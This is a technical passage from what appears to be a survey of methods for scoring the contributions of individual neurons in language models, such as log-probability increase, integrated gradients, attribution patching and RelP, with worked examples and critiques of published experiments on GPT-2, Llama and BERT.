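The subtracted term is a kind of average of the neuron's contributions to all tokens, weighted by how likely each token already was. It is 1.19 for the neuron that adds 3, 1, 1, 1 and 4.19 for the one that adds 6, 4, 4, 4, so both neurons score 1.81.

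This score isn't proportional to the activation. Doubling the activation turns 3, 1, 1, 1 into 6, 2, 2, 2, but the log probability rises by 3.00, which is less than twice 1.81. The rise can't exceed 3.44, because a probability can't exceed 1. The log probability can fall without limit, and reversing the sign of 6, 2, 2, 2 lowers it by 3.97.

The sum over the vocabulary also makes the score more expensive, because it requires the full table of dot products between neurons and tokens, which for Llama-7B has more than 11 billion entries. A shortcut is to replace the subtracted term by the ordinary probability-weighted average of the contributions:

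$$a_i \Big(u_w - \sum_{w'} p_{w'}(x)\, u_{w'}\Big) \cdot v_i$$

The vector in brackets is the same for every neuron in a layer, so the shortcut needs only about as much computation as the direct score. In the example, the shortcut gives 1.94, while the exact figure is 1.81. The shortcut is a simple example of the gradient scores that the next section covers.

### Why a positive projection need not raise the probability

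The last row of the table contradicts a claim in several papers. Geva and colleagues (2022) write the probability of $w$ after a neuron's contribution is added as proportional to $e^{u_w \cdot x}\, e^{s_w}$ and call the softmax normaliser a constant. They conclude from this that a neuron raises a token's probability whenever $s_w$ is positive and lowers it whenever $s_w$ is negative. Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, make much the same claim about the "effective score" they use to measure neurons in multilingual models.

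For a given vector, the normaliser is the same for every token, but adding the neuron changes the vector and therefore the normaliser. A neuron that adds 1, 1, 1 and 3 to the logits of the four tokens has a positive score for the first token, but it raises the most likely token's logit by more, so the first token's probability drops from 3.2% to 0.6%.

The formula is still correct for comparing two tokens. If a neuron contributes $s_w$ to one and $s_{w'}$ to the other, it multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exactly $e^{s_w - s_{w'}}$, because both have the same normaliser. The claim about the sign also usually holds for tokens near the top of a neuron's vocabulary projection, as Yu and Ananiadou note. In a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, those with the largest contributions tend to gain probability from the rest. The claim is more likely to fail for tokens with small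 positive scores.

### Log-probability increase at the neuron's own layer

To apply the formula we have to choose the vector $x$. Yu and Ananiadou take the residual vector at the last position just before the neuron's layer adds its output, $x^l = r^{l-1} + A^l$, and define the **log-probability increase** as

$$I_i^{l}(w) = \log p_w\!\left(x^{l} + a_i^{l} v_i^{l}\right) - \log p_w\!\left(x^{l}\right)$$

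The score is computed by adding each neuron's contribution to the same $x^l$, without the contributions of the layer's other neurons. Like the direct score, it needs only one forward pass.

The definition treats $x^l$ as if it were the final residual vector. Vocabulary projection makes the same assumption about output vectors. If the early layers use different coordinates from the unembedding matrix, as Geva and colleagues suggested in 2020, then $p_w(x^l)$ at layer 3 isn't a meaningful prediction, and a neuron's effect on it isn't meaningful either.

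Even in later layers, where the decoded predictions make more sense, the tokens competing with the target at layer $l$ may differ from those competing with it at the end. Suppose a neuron adds 2 to the logit of "Paris" and nothing to any other token. If "Paris" has a probability of 3% at layer $l$ before this addition, the neuron raises its log probability by 1.82. If later layers then bring "Paris" up to 90%, subtracting the neuron's contribution from the final logits would lower the log probability by only 0.49. The score therefore measures how much a neuron moved a partial prediction, which can differ a good deal from its direct effect on the output.

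The published formula leaves out normalisation, so anyone who implements the score must choose a scale to divide by. Residual vectors usually grow with depth, so using the scale at the neuron's own layer instead of the final one favours earlier neurons. For example, if the scale is 2 at the neuron's layer and 6 at the end, a raw contribution of 3.0 counts as 1.5 logits by the local scale and 0.5 by the final one.

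Yu and Ananiadou also wanted the score of a group to be close to the sum of its members' scores. The sum is exact for whole layers, because each layer starts from the vector where the previous one stopped, but only approximate for single neurons. On questions about capital cities in Llama-7B, the scores of the feed-forward layers total 4.30, while the scores of their individual neurons total 5.1. On questions about languages, the totals are 1.74 and 2.5.

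Positive and negative scores also largely cancel in these totals. For capitals, the positive scores add up to 77.6, so the negative ones add up to about −72.5. The top 100 neurons have a combined score of 6.3, which is only about 8% of the positive total, so the paper's observation that their score is similar to the total for all neurons is less impressive than it sounds.

Later papers have adopted the score with few changes. *ACE* (2025), on editing facts that a model must combine in several steps, states that the score is approximately additive and sums it over neurons to rank whole layers. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) extends the score to models in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts. It multiplies a neuron's contribution by the router's weight for that neuron's expert before applying the formula. Log probability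 remains a common output measure, though Shilov and colleagues, for instance, combine it with gradients.

### Eight scores compared on GPT2-large and Llama-7B

Yu and Ananiadou compared their score with seven others that also need only one forward pass. From TriviaQA, they took trivia questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. They kept those where the correct answer was among the model's ten most likely tokens and ranked above every other word of its type. That left 1,350 sentences for GPT2-large and 3,141 for Llama-7B.

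For each sentence, the researchers selected the ten feed-forward neurons with the highest scores for the correct answer, set their parameters to zero and ran the model again. A score was effective if the correct answer became less likely. The table lists the scores from most to least effective in Llama-7B. "Rank" is the correct answer's position in the neuron's vocabulary projection.

| Score used to choose ten neurons | Formula | GPT2-large: probability (%) | GPT2-large: log probability | Llama-7B: probability (%) | Llama-7B: log probability |
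|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 7.1 | −3.15 | 21.5 | −2.24 |
| Log-probability increase | $\log p_w(x + av) - \log p_w(x)$ | 3.4 | −4.06 | 9.2 | −3.91 |
| Probability increase | $p_w(x + av) - p_w(x)$ | 3.7 | −3.92 | 10.0 | −3.57 |
| Projection only | $\log p_w(av)$ | 3.6 | −3.91 | 10.8 | −3.35 |
| Activation size and rank | $\lvert a \rvert / \mathrm{rank}$ | 4.0 | −3.80 | 13.0 | −3.06 |
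| Rank | $1 / \mathrm{rank}$ | 5.8 | −3.40 | 18.1 | −2.49 |
| Length of output vector | $\lVert v \rVert$ | 7.1 | −3.14 | 21.3 | −2.25 |
| Activation size times length | $\lvert a \rvert \lVert v \rVert$ | 8.1 | −3.06 | 22.6 | −2.39 |
| Activation size | $\lvert a \rvert$ | 8.6 | −3.10 | 22.9 | −2.35 |

Log-probability increase ranks first in both models, including when the measure is based on the answer's rank among all tokens. The table shows most clearly that a score has to involve the target token. Removing the neurons chosen by the three scores that leave it out barely lowered the answer's probability or even raised it. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that many highly active neurons support competing tokens, which would explain why removing them raised the answer's probability. In Llama-7B, though, removing the most active neurons raised the average probability but lowered the average log probability,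 so it must have raised the answer's probability on some sentences and sharply reduced it on others.

The margin over the projection-only score is much smaller, 9.2% against 10.8% in Llama-7B, and the table has no error bars. The projection-only score decodes the neuron's contribution without the residual vector, which is equivalent to computing the log-probability increase as if all tokens were equally likely beforehand. For a neuron with small contributions, it is nearly the same as the direct contribution score minus its mean. The paper describes it as similar to direct logit attribution, but the table has no row for the direct contribution score itself, so we can't tell from it how much worse that score would have done.

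Combining activation size with rank worked nearly as well as the leading scores in GPT2-large but fell further behind in Llama-7B. This might be partly because activations in Llama's gated layers can be strongly negative, in which case the formula gives a neuron a high score for a token it demotes.

These results come from two old models and one kind of question. The comparison also leaves out gradient-based methods, an omission Yu and Ananiadou list as a limitation. The test favours scores based on the answer's log probability, because that log probability is also one of the outcomes it measures. It is still a real test, because zeroing a neuron also changes what later layers do.

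A later comparison gave a very different ranking. In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) ran similar scores on GPT2-large and measured the probability of the last word in hateful Wikipedia comments after disabling ten neurons. That probability averaged 0.7% when they chose the neurons by activation size, and 85.3% when they used either the projection-only score or the probability-increase score.

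The test covered only ten sentences, so it is weak evidence against the earlier ranking. The results also don't show how log-probability increase would have done, because the baseline with that name measures how much the top token's log probability falls when the neuron is ablated, not how much it rises at the neuron's own layer. The token's starting probability probably matters too. The last words seem to have been nearly certain at first, since disabling the ten neurons with the longest output vectors left them at 98.7%. Almost any serious damage to the model will lower a probability that high. In the trivia data, the answer was usually far from certain, so the same damage could just as easily lower the probability of competing tokens.

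### Why probability increase selects the deepest layers

Ranking neurons by probability increase worked almost as well as ranking them by log-probability increase, but the top neurons came from different depths. In Llama-7B, the top neurons by probability increase were all in layers 23 to 31, counting from 0, while those for the other two leading scores came from layer 17 onwards.

This is because the answer's probability is tiny until late in the model. Suppose two neurons each add 1 to the answer's logit and leave the other logits alone. The earlier neuron acts when the answer's probability is 0.01% and raises it by 0.017 percentage points, while the other acts near the end, when the probability is 20%, and raises it by about 20 points, over a thousand times as much. The log probability rises by 1.00 and 0.70, respectively.

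Yu and Ananiadou checked this on their own data. For each sentence, they drew a straight line from the initial token vector at the last position to the final residual vector, decoded 61 evenly spaced points along it, and averaged the results. Log probability rose steadily over roughly the first 40 steps and more slowly after that, while probability rose mostly over the last 20. The same neuron vector therefore increases probability more when it is added late and log probability more when it is added early. GPT2-large gave similar curves.

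A straight line is a simplification, because the real residual vector doesn't follow one, but it shows that the depth of the selected neurons depends partly on the formula. A finding that "the important neurons are in the last few layers" should therefore state which score was used. Log-probability increase has the opposite weakness, since the same contribution gets a lower score once the answer is already likely. The paper leaves a better treatment of the deepest layers to future work.

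### Comparing a neuron's score between two runs

Many neurons get a high score on a prompt for reasons unrelated to the step a researcher is studying. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2024) addresses this with **comparative neuron analysis**, which scores every neuron by log-probability increase in two runs and ranks neurons by the change in score. The two runs can use the same prompt before and after altering the model, or two different prompts in the same model.

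They applied it to arithmetic in Llama-7B. First they looked for important attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, by disabling each of the model's 1,024 heads in turn and testing the model on two-digit problems. Disabling most heads made little difference, but disabling head 22 in layer 17 reduced accuracy from 74.8% to 53.4%. On addition alone, accuracy fell from 96.8% to 42.9%.

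They then gave the model the prompt "3+5=", with and without that head, and compared every neuron's score for the answer "8". The three neurons they discuss all have words for eight among their top tokens.

| Neuron | Score with the head | Score without it | Activation with the head | Activation without it | Some top tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 28, no. 3696 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 6.21 | 0.95 | 8, eight, VIII, huit |
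| Layer 25, no. 7164 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 8.44 | 2.08 | six, eight, acht, twelve |
| Layer 19, no. 5769 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 3.79 | 1.28 | eight, VIII, 8, III |

A change in this score can be hard to interpret, because it also depends on the residual vector, which changes when the head is missing. Here that hardly matters. The layer-28 neuron keeps about 15% of its activation and 16% of its score, and the proportions are nearly as close for the other two. So the scores fell mainly because the neurons were less active, which supports the paper's explanation that the head activates neurons that promote the answer. (The paper also traces earlier neurons that help to activate these ones, sometimes called query neurons, which belong to the later section on indirect effects.)

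To test whether this held beyond one sum, Yu and Ananiadou found the top neurons for every one-digit addition and subtraction problem. In one test they disabled only those neurons, and in another they disabled the rest of the roughly 165,000 feed-forward neurons in layers 17 to 31.

| Top neurons per problem | Fall in accuracy when disabled (%) | Fall in accuracy when only these remain in layers 17–31 (%) |
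|---|---|---|
| 99 | 100 | 3.9 |
| 50 | 96.0 | 7.8 |
| 30 | 89.5 | 13.2 |
| 20 | 86.8 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 68.4 | 38.2 |

They conclude that these neurons contain almost all the information needed to predict the answer. The left-hand column is good evidence that the model depends on these neurons. The right-hand column is weaker evidence than it looks, because they selected the neurons separately for each problem and by their effect on the correct answer. If one keeps the 99 neurons that most increase the probability of "8" and removes nearly everything that might support "7" or "9", the model has a good chance of producing "8" whatever the original computation was. A useful control would be to select neurons for "7" on the same prompt and see whether the model answers "7". All the attention layers and the first 17 feed-forward layers also remained intact, so the result concerns only the last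 stage of the computation.

The pattern was less clear in other cases. For one-digit division, where a different head matters most, disabling the top 99 neurons lowered accuracy by 84.6%, but keeping only those neurons still lowered it by 48.7%. In another model, GPT-J, the corresponding drops for two-digit subtraction were 58.4% and 37.5%. The samples appear to be small, since the percentages are consistent with test sets of about 76, 39 and 24 problems. Shilov and colleagues cite more recent work on Llama-3.1-8B by Feucht and colleagues (2026), who found 28 neurons in a single layer that carry out addition across several tasks.

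A pruning experiment in the same paper had a better control. Yu and Ananiadou compared the original Llama-7B with a version fine-tuned on arithmetic and listed the 500 neurons that changed most on each one-digit problem. They removed all the others in layers 17 to 31, which left about 5%, and fine-tuned the pruned model. It solved 82.3% of a set of two-digit problems, compared with 89.3% for the fine-tuned model without pruning. A model that kept the same number of randomly chosen neurons solved 17.1%. The neurons selected on one-digit problems were therefore also useful on two-digit problems.

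They used the two-prompt version to study gender bias. For the target "nurse", they compared scores on "A woman works as a" with scores on "A man works as a". One layer-19 neuron, with "nurse", "secretary" and "typing" among its top tokens, had an activation of 3.39 on the first prompt and 0.14 on the second. They repeated this for 32 professions and disabled the 18 neurons that contributed most to the differences. This reduced the average gender gap in a profession's log probability from 1.26 to 0.81, so most of the bias remained.

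## Scoring neurons with gradients

Both scores so far apply the unembedding matrix to a neuron's output vector, so they leave out how later layers respond. To measure a neuron's total effect, we could zero it and run the model again, but every neuron needs a separate run. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in Chinchilla 70B. Gradients give an estimate for all of them from a single backward pass. The estimate is sometimes badly wrong, and several later methods are attempts to correct it.

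### Activation times gradient

The gradient of an output measure $m$ with respect to an activation $a_i$ is the rate at which $m$ changes when we change $a_i$ slightly and recompute every later layer. Multiplying the gradient by the activation gives the score:

$$G_i = a_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

A neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.4 scores 0.8, which is how far the measure would fall if we lowered the activation to zero and the gradient stayed at 0.4. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, produces the gradients for all neurons at all positions in one backward pass, which takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes. Activation times gradient therefore takes little enough computation to use on single neurons. Yu and Ananiadou considered existing attribution techniques too computationally intensive for this, which is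 true of methods that need separate runs for each neuron.

For a neuron in the last layer, at the last position, the score equals the direct contribution score. With the token's logit as the measure and the normalisation scale $\rho$ frozen, the logit is a sum in which the neuron's term is $a_i^L(\tilde{u}_w \cdot v_i^L)/\rho$. No later layer can respond, so

$$\frac{\partial z_w}{\partial a_i^{L}} = \frac{\tilde{u}_w \cdot v_i^{L}}{\rho}, \qquad G_i^{L} = \frac{a_i^{L}\,(\tilde{u}_w \cdot v_i^{L})}{\rho}$$

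In an earlier layer, write $q^l$ for the gradient of the measure with respect to the residual vector just after layer $l$, at the neuron's position. The neuron adds $a_i^l v_i^l$ to that vector, so the chain rule gives

$$G_i^{l} = a_i^{l}\,(q^{l} \cdot v_i^{l})$$

This has the same form as the direct contribution score, with $q^l$ in place of the unembedding vector. Unlike the unembedding vector, $q^l$ accounts for every route from layer $l$ to the output, through later attention and feed-forward layers as well as straight along the residual stream, so it changes with the prompt and the position. The early "France" neuron from the first section can therefore get a high score, even though its direct effect on "Paris" is zero.

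If we don't freeze the normalisation, the gradient also includes the neuron's effect on the scale. The invented neuron from earlier lowered a logit by 1.0 only by raising the scale from 2 to 6. Activation times gradient gives it −0.37, which has the right sign but is only about a third of the effect, because the slope at a scale of 6 poorly approximates the change over such a wide range.

Shilov and colleagues used a first-order score of this general kind in their study of ten million prompts, and checked it against neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found by a different method. Feucht and colleagues had learned which directions in the model mattered causally for specific arithmetic tasks, then looked for neurons whose output vectors pointed along them. The 40 neurons with the highest mean scores on arithmetic prompts included between 60.7% and 93.3% of these neurons, depending on the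 task. This overlap is encouraging because the score used no knowledge of the tasks, but it provides little evidence about early neurons because Shilov and colleagues scored only the last position.

### Integrated gradients and "knowledge neurons"

A gradient is the slope at one point, while zeroing a neuron changes its activation from its actual value to zero. For the neuron that added 3, 1, 1 and 1 to four logits, the shortcut in the previous section used the slope at zero activation and estimated a rise of 1.94, when the true rise was 1.81. Using the slope at the neuron's actual activation gives 1.61, and using the slope halfway between the two gives 1.83.

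Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017 for scoring a network's inputs, averages the slopes over the whole range. For an activation $a_i$ and a baseline value $b_i$,

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (a_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}\bigg|_{\,b_i + \alpha(a_i - b_i)} d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual activation.

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, applied this to feed-forward neurons to find the ones that express a particular fact. Their model was BERT-base, which predicts a masked word in a sentence rather than the next token, and has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons. For the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, they gave the model "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank and took the probability of "Dublin" as the output measure. They scored the neurons at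 the position of the blank, with zero as the baseline, and replaced the integral by a sum of 20 steps:

$$\frac{a_i}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} \frac{\partial p}{\partial a_i}\bigg|_{\,\frac{k}{20}a_i}$$

With one step instead of 20, this is simply activation times gradient.

Dai and colleagues ran the method on 27,738 facts from 34 relations, such as "capital of", with several phrasings of each fact. After applying the cut-offs described in the section on thresholds, they kept about four neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. The table compares these neurons with ones chosen by activation alone. The text samples came from a web search, and in the first kind of sample they masked the answer before running the model.

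| | Integrated gradients | Activation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the answer's probability when zeroed | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the answer's probability when doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |
| Mean activation on text with subject and answer | 0.485 | 2.472 |
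| Mean activation on text with the subject only | 0.019 | 2.312 |
| Mean activation on random text | −0.018 | 2.244 |

The changes are relative, so a 29% fall would take a probability of 50% to about 35%. This is a large effect for four neurons out of almost 37,000. But the baseline is easy to beat because it doesn't use the answer. It mostly selected neurons that are active on any text, as the last three rows show.

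The open-source repository *knowledge neurons* replicates the method on a slightly different version of BERT with broadly similar results, except that zeroing a fact's neurons affected unrelated facts a little more. It also extends the method to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, where it scores neurons at the last position of the prompt. Whether such neurons really store a fact is disputed, and that question belongs with the intervention tests.

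### What the integral measures

Dai and colleagues' formula moves one neuron from zero to its actual value and leaves the other activations in its layer alone. In that case the exact integral has a simple meaning. Let $f(t)$ be the output measure when we set neuron $i$ to $t$, keep everything before it and beside it unchanged, and recompute the later layers. With zero as the baseline,

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = a_i\int_0^1 f'(\alpha a_i)\,d\alpha = \int_0^{a_i} f'(t)\,dt = f(a_i) - f(0)$$

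The second step substitutes $t = \alpha a_i$, and the third applies the fundamental theorem of calculus. Here $f(a_i)$ is the measure on the normal run, and $f(0)$ is the measure after zero ablation. The exact single-neuron integral therefore equals the total effect of zeroing the neuron. Likewise, a baseline from another prompt gives the effect of resample ablation. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) states more generally that integrated gradients can compute the result of replacing activations with those from another input.

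There is then no reason to compute the integral for one neuron at a time, because a single run with the neuron set to zero gives the exact value, while 20 steps take far more computation and give only an approximation. If Dai and colleagues had followed their formula literally, they would have selected neurons because zeroing them lowered the answer's probability, so the 29% fall in the table would largely repeat the selection criterion. The effect of doubling the activations and the comparison across kinds of text would be better evidence.

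Judging by the running time they report, their program almost certainly scaled all the activations in a layer together instead, and read off every neuron's gradient at each step. It took 13.3 seconds per fact with nine prompts. Moving each of the 36,864 neurons separately through 20 steps on each prompt would take about 6.6 million forward and backward passes, or half a million per second, which is far beyond the GPUs they used. Moving a whole layer at once would take 2,160 passes, or about 160 per second, which is realistic.

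This makes integrated gradients practical to compute, but it changes the meaning of the score. The scores of all the neurons in the layer add up to the effect of zeroing the whole layer at the chosen position, and each neuron's score is its share of that effect. The score no longer has to equal the effect of zeroing the neuron alone. Near the start of the path, the whole layer is almost switched off, so some of the gradients also come from states the model never reaches on real text.

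In another variant, called conductance, the model's input moves from a baseline to its actual value, and the activations change with it. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) proved that a neuron's total conductance equals its integrated gradient along the path that its hidden layer takes as the input moves. Papers call all these versions "integrated gradients", so comparisons of their results should account for the path each one used.

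### When two neurons saturate the output

A neuron's score can be zero or high depending on whether neurons are moved separately or together. Suppose that two neurons have activations $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, and the output is $\min(1, a + b)$. Either neuron alone brings the output to its maximum of 1.

- **Gradient.** At the actual activations, $a + b = 2$, which is well past the point where the output stops rising. A small change in $a$ does nothing, so the gradient is 0, and activation times gradient is 0 for both neurons.
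- **Integral with one neuron moving.** With $b$ fixed at 1, the output is $\min(1, a + 1) = 1$ for every $a$ from 0 to 1. The slope is 0 along the whole path, so the score is 0. Zeroing $a$ alone likewise changes nothing.
- **Integral with both neurons moving.** At step $\alpha$ the output is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. The slope with respect to $a$ is 1 until $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0 afterwards, so its average is 0.5. Each neuron scores 0.5, and the two scores add up to the output of 1.

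A simpler kind of saturation involves only one neuron. A notebook by Potts uses an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so input times gradient is 0 even though the output is 1. Integrating the gradient from $x = 0$ to $x = 2$ gives the correct score of 1, because the path crosses the part where the function rises. In the two-neuron case, the path for a single neuron never leaves the flat part.

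A score of 0 is correct if we want to know whether the output would change without this one neuron. Scoring both neurons 0 is misleading if we want the set of neurons that produced the output, since zeroing both takes the output from 1 to 0. As the backup components mentioned earlier show, this kind of redundancy is common enough in trained models that a score of 0 should not count as proof that a neuron did nothing.

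### Attribution patching and its false negatives

Activation times gradient compares a neuron's activation with zero. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, compares it with the activation on a contrasting prompt. If $x$ is the original prompt and $x'$ the contrasting one, the score is

$$P_i = \big(a_i(x') - a_i(x)\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}\bigg|_{x}$$

This score estimates how the measure would change if we ran the model on $x$ but gave the neuron its activation from $x'$. A neuron that supports the original answer therefore gets a negative score, although many papers reverse the sign or take the absolute value. The method needs two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts.

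*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this method to single neurons and gives a grammatical example. A neuron that is strongly active for "keys" and weakly active for "key" has a large difference in activation. If the model's choice of verb is also sensitive to that neuron, the gradient is large too, and so is the neuron's score, which is the product of the two. The score is near zero if the neuron has no influence on the verb or is equally active for both words. The two prompts must have the same number of tokens so that their positions correspond.

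Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching as a filter. They ranked the neurons by the absolute value of the estimate, then measured the true effect of the highest-ranked ones by replacing their activations. The second step corrects falsely high scores, but a neuron with a falsely low score may never reach it, so they concentrated on these false negatives and found two main causes.

One cause is saturation, especially in attention. An attention head compares vectors called queries and keys, and a softmax turns the results into weights between 0 and 1 that set how much each position counts. When a weight is already close to 0 or 1, the softmax is almost flat, so the gradient-based estimate of the effect of changing a query or key is close to zero. But replacing the query or key with its value from the other prompt may change the weight a lot. The improved version, AtP\*, recomputes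 the attention weights exactly with the replaced query or key, and uses gradients only for the rest of the model. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes. It corrects only the scores of the queries and keys themselves, so a neuron that acts by changing a saturated attention weight can still get too low a score.

The other cause, which affects neurons more directly, is that small errors in estimating large effects can hide a neuron when those effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron's direct effect on the output is +1.0 and a later layer responds with −0.9, so the true total effect is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the later layer's response by 10%, the estimated total is 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the correct value.

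To correct for this, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero, and averages the absolute values of the resulting scores. In the example, dropping the layer that responds leaves an estimate of 1.0, while dropping most other layers leaves 0.01. In a model with 32 layers, the average is about 0.04 (after a small adjustment for the pass that drops the neuron's own layer). This is still less than half the true effect, but it moves the neuron up the ranking.

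In Pythia-12B, an open model, this correction greatly improved the ranks of the three worst false-negative neurons on a prompt about which country a city is in. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which fits the cancellation explanation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. The correction helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to be specific to a prompt.

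Even without the corrections, attribution patching found the most important neurons with less total computation than the alternatives they tried, such as replacing random groups of neurons. It did only somewhat worse on two unrelated passages than on closely matched prompts. They also argue for taking gradients with respect to the activation, rather than the input to the activation function, because the model's output is closer to linear in the activation. If a ReLU neuron is inactive on the original prompt, the gradient with respect to that input is exactly zero, so the score would miss a neuron for Italy that switches on only when the prompt changes from France to Italy.

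All these tests compare scores with the effect of replacing one component at a time. By that standard, a score of 0 for both neurons in the saturation example is correct, so AtP\* doesn't address that kind of redundancy.

### RelP rule by rule

Relevance patching, or RelP (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with one from a simplified copy of the model. The copy gives the same output on the prompt, but its backward pass treats certain quantities as constants. The rules for this backward pass come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes a network's output backwards and divides it among the components at each layer. Arora and colleagues developed the same approach at the same time and applied it to single neurons.

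RelP's backward pass treats the normalisation divisor as a constant, as the direct contribution score does. RelP therefore equals the direct contribution score for a neuron in the last layer when the measure is a logit and the baseline is zero.

**SiLU**, another name for the Swish function in gated layers, is $t \cdot \sigma(t)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$. RelP treats $\sigma(t)$ as a constant, so the function becomes multiplication by a fixed number. At $t = 2$ the output is 1.76, but input times the ordinary gradient gives 2.18. At $t = -2$ the output is −0.24, but input times the gradient gives +0.18, which has the wrong sign. RelP gives the output exactly in both cases. It treats GELU, the function in GPT-2, the same way.

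The output of an attention head is a weighted sum of vectors from earlier positions. RelP treats the weights as constants and passes gradients only through the vectors. This avoids the saturated softmax, but it gives no credit to a neuron that matters only because it changes where a later head attends.

Both factors of a gated activation depend on the layer's input. In the earlier example, they were 1.76 and 3, for an activation of about 5.3. Multiplying each factor by its gradient gives about 5.3, so their scores would total about 10.6, twice the activation. The half rule corrects this by dividing both gradients by two. Without it, scores would double at each gated layer on a path, and a path through ten such layers would be overcounted by a factor of 1,024.

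In linear layers, RelP normally uses the ordinary gradient. With all these rules, and ignoring bias terms, the scores entering a layer have the same total as the scores leaving it. Arora and colleagues prove this for the Llama 3 architecture. Integrated gradients has a similar property, but needs many backward passes to approximate it, while RelP needs one.

In the saturation example, freezing a factor gives the same scores as integrating while both neurons move together. At $a = b = 1$, we can write $\min(1, a + b)$ as $(a + b) \times 0.5$. If we treat the 0.5 as a constant, as RelP treats $\sigma(t)$, each neuron scores 0.5. This is only an analogy, since transformers contain no such function, but it suggests why RelP can give credit to redundant neurons that an ordinary gradient misses, and why its scores need not match the effect of zeroing one neuron.

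Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with real activation replacement on 100 pairs of sentences in which a model has to name the person who receives something. For the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching's estimates had a correlation of 0.006 with the true effects, and RelP's had 0.956. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. These figures are for whole layer outputs, which change far more between two prompts than a single neuron does, so a linear estimate can have larger errors. They aren't evidence that attribution patching is useless for neurons, and the results of Kramár and colleagues contradict that conclusion.

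### Subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues ran the most detailed test of gradient scores on neurons. They studied subject-verb agreement, using a benchmark by Marks and colleagues that has four sentence templates.

| Template | Text given to the model | Correct verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
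| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

Each sentence has a partner in which the relevant noun is plural instead of singular, or the reverse. For each template, they scored the neurons on 300 training pairs and tested the result on 40 others. They measured the output as the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one. They then averaged each neuron's score over the training pairs and kept the $k$ neurons with the highest averages. Researchers call such a set of neurons a circuit.

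Two numbers describe how good a circuit is. Let $m(M)$ be the measure for the full model, $m(C)$ the measure when every neuron outside the circuit $C$ takes its mean value over the dataset, and $m(\varnothing)$ the measure when all neurons do. **Faithfulness** is the share of the model's performance that the circuit preserves:

$$\mathrm{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

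**Completeness** is the same fraction for the neurons outside the circuit, $\overline{C}$, so it shows how much performance survives when we ablate the circuit itself:

$$\mathrm{Completeness}(C) = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better. Suppose the logit difference between the correct and incorrect verb is 4 in the full model and 0 when all neurons are set to their mean values. If the difference is 3.6 with the circuit alone and 0.8 in the model without the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.2.

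The two measures detect different mistakes. In the saturation example, with ablated neurons set to zero, a circuit that contains only the first neuron has a faithfulness of 1, because that neuron can produce the full output alone. But its completeness is also 1, the worst possible value, because the second neuron, which the circuit leaves out, can also produce the full output alone. A circuit must include both neurons to score well on both measures.

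In their first set of experiments, Arora and colleagues used integrated gradients, with the partner sentence as the baseline, and found that circuits of activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. The results were similar in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Their printed formula varies a single neuron, as Dai and colleagues' does, but they needed only ten backward passes, so they must in practice have varied many neurons at once.

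They then replaced integrated gradients with RelP. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and scoring took one backward pass instead of ten. This counts a neuron once for each position where it appears, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower. RelP did better than integrated gradients in almost every setting they tried, including output coordinates and the residual stream. Part of its advantage may come from the coarse ten-step approximation of integrated gradients, which they describe as imprecise.

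The high-scoring neurons are in plausible places. Arora and colleagues used integrated gradients to select a circuit of 500 neurons for "The secretaries near the cars". At the position of "secretaries", the top neurons were mostly in middle layers, and several responded to grammatical number. One in layer 17, for example, was active on plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", where the model predicts the verb, the top neurons were mostly in the last few layers, and these are the only ones the direct contribution score could have found.

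#### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

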